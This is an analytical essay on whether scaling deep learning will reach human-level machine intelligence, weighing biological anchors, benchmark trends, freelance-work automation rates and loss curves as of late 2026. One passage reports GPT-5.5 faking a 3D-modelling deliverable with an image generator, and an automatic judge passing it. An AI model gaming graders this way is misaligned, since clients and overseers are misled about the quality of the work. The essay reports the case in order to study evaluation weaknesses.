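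Sakana AI made some progress in February 2026 with Doc-to-LoRA, in which one network reads a document and immediately writes a small parameter update for another. Byrnes doesn't count this as real continual learning, because it adds information without building new understanding. Developers also train new models every few months and can include what earlier ones got right, so a series of models can learn even though each one is frozen. But this is too slow for a job where a new employee would learn the company's habits within weeks.

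Learning speed is the main objection in a November 2025 post, *AI won’t achieve general intelligence through scaling*. AlphaStar practised StarCraft for the equivalent of 60,000 years, after first studying human games. Even a human professional who had played 16 hours a day from birth to age 35 would have only 23 years of practice, so AlphaStar needed over 2,500 times as much. The post argues that a system that learns this slowly will fail whenever the world changes, which happens in almost every job.

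A factor of 2,500 is manageable if the practice can take place on a computer. Genewein and colleagues estimated that effective computation grows tenfold a year, and at that rate it would grow by a factor of 2,500 in about three and a half years. The factor is a much bigger problem when the experience comes from patients, customers or negotiations, because nobody can provide 2,500 times as many. The post also claims that no language model had ever produced a correct new idea in any academic field, but the mathematical results of 2026 have refuted this.

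### How large the factor would have to be

A sceptic who shows that gradient descent gets stuck raises *M* only if the trap holds back deep learning more than evolution, because evolution gets stuck as well. In the human eye, nerve fibres run in front of the light-sensitive cells and leave a blind spot where they pass through the retina. In octopus eyes the fibres run behind these cells, so there is no blind spot. Mammals haven't corrected the fault in hundreds of millions of years, probably because animals with intermediate designs would see worse. A trap that would also stop nearly all evolving lineages belongs in the luck factor.

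This illustration assumes that engineered evolution needs 10³⁵ FLOP, which is the evolutionary anchor's 10⁴¹ FLOP divided by a speedup of 10⁶, with no correction for luck. The table starts from Grok 4's 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 2025 and assumes that effective computation, measured by 2025 methods, grows tenfold a year until 2030. After that, it assumes that spending stops growing and that better hardware and algorithms multiply effective computation by 4.5 a year.

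| Year | Effective computation of the largest run (FLOP) | Largest *M* at which deep learning succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 5 × 10³¹ | 0.0005 |
| 2035 | 9 × 10³⁴ | 0.9 |
| 2040 | 2 × 10³⁸ | about 2,000 |
| 2050 | 6 × 10⁴⁴ | about 6 billion |

On these assumptions, deep learning would fail to reach HLMI by 2040 only if *M* were above about 2,000. A sceptic who accepts the earlier illustrative figure of 10⁻⁵ for a gradient's advantage would have to argue that traps multiply the computation by about 200 million. The later rows depend heavily on the growth rate. If effective computation only doubled each year after 2030, the limit on *M* for 2050 would be about 500 instead of six billion.

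The table also treats all computation as equally easy to scale. The November 2025 post cites the philosopher Toby Ord's calculation that increasing reinforcement learning by the same factor again would take five times the electricity the world generates in a year. That would be a serious limit if methods stayed the same, but better algorithms and chips reduce the energy needed.

A single large number is also a poor description of being stuck. In Manufactoria, ordinary reinforcement learning might have needed an enormous amount of computation, or might never have succeeded. With a different reward, the same model learned the puzzles in several hundred steps. The method factor therefore depends both on gradient descent and on how well engineers can diagnose a failure, whereas evolution had no one to change the reward when progress stopped.

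A sceptic who expects deep learning to fail because of its method needs to identify an obstacle that evolution overcame and that remains after developers have tried other rewards, training sequences and network designs. The most plausible candidate is learning to form new concepts and build on them for years, because the evidence that models can do this is weaker than the evidence for other abilities.

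## What scaling has achieved by the end of 2026

An optimist about current deep learning should expect models from bigger training runs to take over one kind of human work after another, without stalling for long on any large category. If the lifetime anchor is roughly right, the remaining gaps should close while training computation is still within a few orders of magnitude of today's.

Sceptics of scaling expect different kinds of failure. If useful data is rare, scores should climb on tasks that a computer can grade and barely move on the rest. If deep learning gets stuck, progress should level off even as budgets keep growing. If evolution was so lucky that HLMI takes 10⁴⁷ FLOP, today's training runs are about 10²⁰ times too small and should produce nothing resembling human-level work. A computer-checked proof of a famous conjecture is therefore strong evidence against extreme evolutionary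 luck, but it would not surprise someone who thinks useful data is rare, because proofs are easy to grade.

### Benchmarks and open problems

Epoch AI combines the results of many benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) scores 130 on it, and GPT-5 (August 2025) scores 150. The best score rose from 126 for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 162 for Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. In its newsletter of November 11, 2026, Epoch AI gave Claude Fable 5.2 a record 174. Scores for the same model have differed by up to three points between Epoch's publications, so small gaps mean little. The index has no human baseline, so it is better for measuring the speed of progress than the remaining distance to human-level performance.

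An overall score can hide uneven skills. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports that GPT-6 Astra led the index. The model scored 170 on mathematics but 164 on software engineering, where it was three points behind Claude Fable 5.1.

Tier 4 of FrontierMath, Epoch's hardest set of mathematics problems, was a useful test for just over a year. The best score was about 5 percent when the tier appeared in July 2025. According to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), GPT-6 Astra had reached 97.6 percent on a revised version by September 2026 and had solved the only problem that no AI had yet solved.

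Models also solved math problems that had been open for decades. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart, as The Decoder reported. In October OpenAI announced a proof of the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus, in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026). In November Anthropic and OpenAI each released an AI-written proof that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of the P ≠ NP problem that had been open since the late 1970s. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson described both proofs in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026). GeekRadar's *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (2026) covers six papers dated December 4, in which an OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional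 Poincaré conjecture, a major question in topology.

Most attempts still fail. OpenAI gave one model about 4,000 open math problems, mostly with a single prompt each, and reported solutions or progress on 372 of them, or about 9 percent. But a mathematician who made progress on 372 open problems would be the most productive in history.

These results undermine most of the argument from evolutionary luck, at least for networks that learn from human text. They are also hard to reconcile with the idea that deep learning stalled some time ago. They do much less to answer sceptics about data, who can point out that mathematics has better automatic checks than almost any other field.

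### Work that people are paid for

The Remote Labor Index is a better test of that sceptic's view. It consists of 240 self-contained freelance projects in 23 fields, including architecture, video animation and data analysis. Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index* reports that the projects total over 6,000 hours of professional work worth more than $140,000, or about 25 hours and $580 each. Human evaluators compare the AI's work on each project with a paid professional's. The automation rate is the share of projects on which they judge the AI's work at least as good.

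The best agent scored 2.5 percent when Mazeika and colleagues (2025) introduced the index. The later figures up to Fable 5 come from the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, and the latest from Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

| System | Date of launch | Automation rate |
|---|---|---|
| Best agent when the index appeared | October 2025 | 2.5 percent |
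| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 4.2 percent |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | May 2026 | 8.3 percent |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 15.8 percent |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 41.3 percent |

Some of the rise came from better tools around the models. For the tests of Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, the Center for AI Safety gave each model a desktop with more than 30 professional programs and up to 24 hours per project. It also added a second agent that criticised the work as a demanding client would, which improved the results. Even so, a sixteenfold increase in 13 months is far more than a strong believer in hard paths should have expected, since few of these projects can be checked automatically.

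The freelance projects also suggest that the kind of work matters more than its length. A model's success rate did not fall as the time a human needed went up. Current models could finish some digital art and coding in minutes that would take a person hours, but they failed at jobs that are quick for a professional, such as transcribing music or playtesting a real-time game. Within coding, however, longer tasks do tend to be harder for AI. The freelance results matter for the anchors that depend on the effective horizon length, because those anchors imply that long tasks take much more compute to learn than short ones.

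Reliable graders are still scarce even for the newest systems, which keeps the narrower version of the hard paths hypothesis plausible. The Center for AI Safety built an automatic judge and tuned it to match human verdicts on older AI models. It then passed 17.9 percent of the projects by GPT-5.5, a newer model, while human judges passed 6.3 percent. In one project, GPT-5.5 had to model a bathroom in 3D and submit a realistic picture of the result. It built a crude, malformed 3D model and made the picture with an image generator. A judge could catch this only by inspecting the 3D file, and AI judges are weak at the same software skills as AI workers. Training an AI on such a judge's verdicts would therefore reward it for faking the picture.

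Work inside an organisation has proved harder for AI models than freelance projects. In an experiment described in *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026), Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks from its own staff's work, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles. The staff graded the results by the standards they apply to one another. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65 percent of the requirements on average. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the newer models Epoch tested in November, including the two at the top of the capabilities index, met the standard for an employee.

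Hong and colleagues give several reasons why models do better on benchmarks than at useful work. Benchmark designers favour tasks that are easy to grade and often set the difficulty by what earlier models could do rather than by what people can do. Developers sometimes train for the test. Real tasks also require finding out the context. A model that scores 65 percent may save a person most of the work or none of it, depending on whether the person can quickly supply the missing third.

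Physical work falls outside the definition of HLMI, but it bears on whether intelligence needs a body. In *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (Artificial Analysis, 2026), general-purpose language models controlled a simulated humanoid, and the best of them, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts. In *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Google DeepMind, 2026), a humanoid robot running specialised models picked and packed car parts on a production line with 96 percent success, but the task was repetitive and most adults could learn it in an hour. The language model's result is perhaps more surprising, because its developers trained it mainly for other things. It suggests that a system can gain some control of a body after learning most of what it knows without one.

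### What the loss curve adds

Benchmarks become less useful over time, so OpenAI's Pachocki proposed tracking the loss of base models instead, and in November 2026 he published OpenAI's own record of it. His figures are for log-perplexity, the natural logarithm of perplexity, which is the same as the loss.

On a fixed set of OpenAI's code, GPT-3.5 had a log-perplexity of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. A model at about 0.76 began producing major results in mathematics, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). These values mean that GPT-3.5's uncertainty about the next token was equivalent to a choice among 2.7 equally likely tokens, and the mathematical model's to a choice among 2.1. That small difference separates a chatbot that struggled with school algebra from a system that does research. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities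 between 0.68 and 0.70. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who has warned about AI risk since the 2000s, as remarking that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which point on this scale.

The evaluation group METR fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's figures, leaving out an internal model. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham found that log-perplexity fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards. Standard scaling laws would suggest that the decline slows, because each tenfold increase in computation removes a fixed fraction of a shrinking loss.

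It is tempting to read the faster fall as a triumph for scaling, but a scaling law describes what happens when developers add computation and leave the method alone. Suppose OpenAI had been increasing its training computation fivefold a year through 2025. Making the loss fall seven times as fast by the same means would take seven times as many orders of magnitude each year, or an increase of

5⁷ ≈ 78,000 times a year

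Nobody can build data centres that fast. If the loss falls below what scaling alone predicts, something else must have improved, such as the data, the architecture or the training procedure.

OpenAI's training computation may not have grown steadily, though. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a post on LessWrong, argues that OpenAI failed to scale up this stage of training for about two years, then solved the problem in early 2026, when it applied two years of accumulated research at once and used spare computation it already had. If so, part of the acceleration is delayed ordinary scaling and should fade once OpenAI has caught up. The amount of extra computation needed depends on the exponent in the scaling law. With an exponent of 0.05, reducing the loss from 0.88 to 0.72 requires about 50 times as much computation, and OpenAI's unused capacity might have supplied part of that. Raschka (2026),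 in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, wished that OpenAI had plotted the loss against training computation instead of dates. That chart would go a long way towards showing how much of the acceleration is delayed scaling.

There are also doubts about the measurement. OpenAI acknowledges that its test set is small, and newer models split text into tokens differently. The philosopher Toby Ord suggested that the curve might reflect a growing share of code in the training data. Ivanov tested a similar worry in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, using models whose parameters anyone can download. Loss on code, web pages and miscellaneous text correlated strongly, and his main result hardly depended on which he used. This makes Ord's explanation less likely, but OpenAI's models could differ from the ones Ivanov tested. In December, Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's loss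 curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, and it also falls over time.

### How much of the progress came from scale

At least four things improved at once: the amount of training computation, the efficiency of the methods, reinforcement learning, and the computation models use while answering. Pretraining loss measures only the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Mowshowitz points out that this loss changed little between GPT-4 in March 2023 and GPT-5.2 in December 2025. Over the same period, Epoch AI's index rose from 126 to 153. Most of OpenAI's progress in those years therefore came from what happened after pretraining.

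Pairs of similar models help to separate the causes. The gains below come from Epoch AI's scores.

| Comparison | Main difference | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o to GPT-4.5 | Larger pretraining run | 8.8 |
| GPT-4o to o3 | Reinforcement learning and longer reasoning | 18.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3 to DeepSeek-R1 | Reinforcement learning and longer reasoning | 6.6 |
| GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.5 Pro | More computation per answer | 3.0 |

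The comparison between GPT-4o and o3 is the most striking because they had about the same pretraining loss. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, gives an even larger gap of 22 points and attributes much of it to reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5, OpenAI's attempt to improve mainly by making the base model larger, gained less than half as much as o3, which came out less than two months later.

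None of these pairs completely isolates one cause. Reinforcement learning teaches a model to use a long chain of reasoning, so each helps less without the other. Reinforcement learning also depends on good pretraining. The small gain for GPT-5.5 Pro shows only that giving more time to a model that already reasons at length has diminishing returns.

Ivanov estimated the split more systematically. He predicted the index scores of 19 reasoning models, released between January 2025 and July 2026, from each model's release date and its base model's loss. At a fixed loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year. The best downloadable models improved by 13.3 points a year in total, so about half of the progress (95 percent confidence interval, 35 to 75 percent) would have happened with no improvement in pretraining loss. Ivanov thinks the result may not apply to the leading companies' private models, but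 it is consistent with OpenAI's history.

Reinforcement learning may have raised the rate of progress once rather than every year. The index was rising about 6 points a year before reasoning models appeared in September 2024, and the best scores rose about 14 points a year afterwards. The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist argues in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that this was mostly an acceleration at OpenAI. Anthropic's rate of progress also roughly doubled in late 2025. Many people credited coding agents, but nostalgebraist thinks Anthropic may just have adopted large-scale reinforcement learning later than OpenAI did. If so, forecasters should not count both accelerations as evidence that AI will speed up its own development.

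Even in pretraining, some of the progress has come from better methods. Epoch's estimates imply that the leading companies' physical computation grew 3.6-fold a year from 2020 to 2025, while better methods made each unit of computation three times as effective every year. Measured in orders of magnitude, physical computation contributed about 54 percent of the growth in effective computation and better methods 46 percent.

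Much of what forecasters call algorithmic progress may be better data. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, took the published training recipe and the public collection of text from each year between 2019 and 2025, trained small models on combinations of them, and compared the results on ten benchmarks. Over those six years, better data made training 12 times as efficient, while better models made it 3.7 times as efficient. The older collection held only pages that enough Reddit users had recommended. The newer ones drew on the whole web and used filters trained to select the text that helps a model most.

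This complicates the argument about hard paths. Developers needed better data, as Ngo expected, but they found it by trying different filters and measuring the results, not by working out how human intelligence evolved. But Patel and Han trained with at most 10¹⁹ FLOP, and they suspect large models gain less from careful filtering. They also think better models contributed mainly by making larger runs possible, which a measure of efficiency doesn't show. Training used to break down in many ways as networks grew, and researchers spent much of those six years fixing these problems.

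### An ordinary improvement or a new method

Whether this record supports the optimist depends on whether reinforcement learning and long reasoning count as current deep learning. Both fit the MTAIR model's description of it, because a reasoning model is still a large network that starts almost blank and learns by gradient descent. Neither was new in 2021, since AlphaGo had combined reinforcement learning with extra computation during play in 2016.

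But they go beyond strict scaling, because they change the method as well as its size. GPT-4.5 was a fairly direct test of any 2020 prediction that a much larger GPT-3 would be enough, with no other training, and it was disappointing next to o3. The prediction that large networks would keep improving as researchers found more ways to use computation has held up very well.

Scott Alexander argues in Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* that the classification matters less than people think. He treats the history of AI as a family tree, with neural networks in the 1950s, modern deep learning around 2010, the transformer architecture behind today's language models in 2017, and reasoning before answering in 2024. Critics who say that AGI needs a new paradigm usually mean one that branched off before the transformer. They would still expect it to use neural networks, and probably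 deep learning.

He then estimates the wait with Lindy's Law, a rule of thumb by which something that has lasted *a* years can expect to last about as long again. In one version, the chance that it ends within the next *x* years is

*x* / (*a* + *x*)

Nine years have passed since the transformer, so the chance of an equally important advance within three years is 3/12, or 25 percent, and the median wait is nine years. For an advance as important as deep learning, the chance is 25 percent within about five years, and the median wait is 16 years. Alexander adds that the companies already have enormous computing power, so they could scale up a new method much faster than they scaled up the transformer.

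The estimate depends heavily on how different the missing idea is from current methods. If HLMI needs something as different from them as neural networks were in the 1950s, the same formula gives a median wait of about 70 years and a 25 percent chance within about 23. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of deep learning, expects AGI to combine deep learning with something else. Someone who agrees with him could add that today's systems already do this in part, because they run programs, use search engines and check their proofs in Lean, a language with strict hand-written rules. The MTAIR model treats neural networks combined with symbolic rules as a separate route to HLMI.

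Calling these systems hybrids stretches the term, though. The network chooses which program to run and finds the proof that Lean checks, much as a mathematician with a laptop would. The critics' point about learning after deployment is stronger, because tool use has not clearly given these systems that ability.

### The biological anchors as forecasts

Cotra's 2020 report put the median date for transformative AI around 2050. Six years later, most forecasters think that is too late. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* traces the error mainly to Cotra's forecast for effective computation, which combines physical computation with the efficiency of methods. She expected it to grow about 3.6-fold a year, but Epoch's data put the actual rate at 10.7-fold.

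| | Expected yearly growth | Actual yearly growth |
|---|---|---|
| Efficiency of methods | 1.3 times | 3.0 times |
| Physical computation | about 2.8 times | 3.6 times |
| Effective computation | 3.6 times | 10.7 times |

Alexander describes the forecast as requiring about 12 orders of magnitude of growth from 2020. That takes 22 years at the expected growth rate and 12 at the actual one, which moves the date from 2042 to 2032. Cotra's own model gave a later date because it assumed growth would slow down.

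Cotra based her rate of algorithmic progress on image classifiers, which implied a gain of 1.7 times a year. She lowered it because nobody could optimise directly for a transformative model that didn't exist yet. Even the unadjusted figure would have been much too low. She also wrote that she had spent the least time on this part of her forecasting model. In an early criticism, nostalgebraist warned that an elaborate calculation might depend on one or two inputs of this kind. Hobbhahn objected that the forecasting model was overconfident because it used fixed growth rates instead of ranges.

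In 2023, Tom Davidson published a version of the model in which AI speeds up its own development. The median forecast was 2043. John Crox later replaced the model's growth rates with Epoch's, which moved the median to 2030. Alexander takes this as a sign that the method was sound except for one or two inputs.

That conclusion is too generous, because growth rates can be checked every year, but the anchors estimate how much computation HLMI requires, which nobody will know until somebody builds it. The revised date of 2030 agrees with what many people in the field expect, but they know about the anchors and the growth in computation, so their agreement is not an independent test. The record does support the choice to measure progress in effective computation. Many critics in 2020 expected AI to advance through unpredictable insights, or hardly at all.

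Alexander also defends averaging such different anchors. The dates barely change if a forecaster keeps only the anchor for a brain-sized network that learns over hours or days, because the highest and lowest anchors roughly cancel out. He misstates the highest anchor as 10⁴⁵ FLOP instead of Cotra's 10⁴¹, but this hardly affects his argument because that anchor has little weight in her forecast.

### Whether different algorithms can share an anchor

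Yudkowsky rejected the whole method. He argued that the number of operations a brain performs depends on the brain's algorithm, and that a different algorithm might need vastly more or fewer to do the same thing. Using the brain's count to predict what a machine will need is like estimating an aeroplane's fuel consumption from how much a bird eats. He also expected researchers to find methods that no smooth trend in efficiency could represent. No amount of money could have bought an aeroplane in 1900, but aeroplanes were for sale by 1920.

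Recent evidence supports part of this. The MTAIR inequality divides the computation needed with 2021 methods by a single number, *A*, to account for later improvements. That works only if a better algorithm saves the same proportion of computation at every scale, and *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) explains that many don't. In its invented example, a technique saves about 10 percent of the computation in a run of 10²⁰ FLOP but 75 percent in a run of 10²⁵ FLOP. Algorithmic improvement since 2020 therefore has no single value. Patel and Han's results for small models show the same problem. The combined gain in those models was 44-fold over six years, or 1.9-fold a year, well below the threefold rate at the frontier.

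In the extreme case, 2020 methods might fail to reach HLMI with any finite amount of computation. Cotra's approach assumes that some finite amount would be enough.

However, Yudkowsky's objection would have misled forecasters about the past six years, because no sudden change of paradigm has made the calculations irrelevant. Reinforcement learning and long reasoning changed the slope of the trend, but forecasters could measure the change within months and extrapolate again. Effective computation has been an adequate guide within deep learning, even though the amount of computation one method needs to match another changes with scale.

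The objection is therefore strongest against inferences from the brain to neural networks, and much weaker against comparisons between one network and the next. A figure of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second for the brain gives no strong reason to prefer 10²⁸ FLOP of training to 10³² for a system that learns differently. It did help to rule out the claims that human-level AI was already affordable in 2000 and that it was permanently out of reach, which is about as much as a comparison between such different machines could do. Yudkowsky was also right about the direction of the error, since he expected HLMI sooner than Cotra did and forecasts have since moved towards his. He reasoned that either deep learning would succeed quickly or researchers would find something better.

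### Whether HLMI has already arrived

Some people think AI has nearly reached human-level intelligence. Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton School who writes about using AI, called Claude Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI, or "jagged AGI", after asking it to start a profitable business and do original academic research. *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026) discusses his account. "Jagged" means that the model is far better than people at some tasks and worse at others that look no harder. A system that proves theorems no mathematician could prove has clearly reached human level in some respects.

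HLMI requires almost all the information-processing work that people are paid for, so strength in mathematics can't make up for failures in graphic design. Fable 5.2 matched professionals on 41.3 percent of freelance projects. The definition also allows different machines to cover different tasks, so the fair comparison is with all models together. In the same test, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra each managed about 21 percent. If the three had never succeeded on the same project, they would have covered

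41.3 + 21 + 21 ≈ 83 percent

Even 83 percent would leave about one project in six undone, and the true figure must be lower because some projects are easy enough for all of them.

A second human would also score below 100 percent on this index. If two equally good professionals did the same project and judges could declare a tie, each would be rated at least as good as the other in at least half of the cases. A human's score may therefore be nearer 60 or 70 percent, and Fable 5.2 is closer to that score than to 100 percent. But the models often fail by a wide margin. The Center for AI Safety showed three examples of Fable 5's work in the summer of 2026 and judged that a client would not accept any of them as finished.

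The projects also leave out much of what the definition includes. Each comes with a written brief, and none requires persuading a colleague, noticing that the client wants the wrong thing or running a department for a year. Epoch's staff tasks are closer to ordinary employment, but no model has met the standard on them. Models also haven't shown that they can learn an unfamiliar job within weeks and keep what they learned. Doing so would satisfy the definition even for work they can't do at first.

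By this definition, the public models of December 2026 are not HLMI. The best private ones may be closer. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI's chart includes an internal model with a clearly lower loss than GPT-6.2 Astra, but nobody outside the company has published tests of how well it does ordinary jobs. Better tests will also be needed, because Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure as they grow. The gap between what models can do and what tests have shown may therefore widen.
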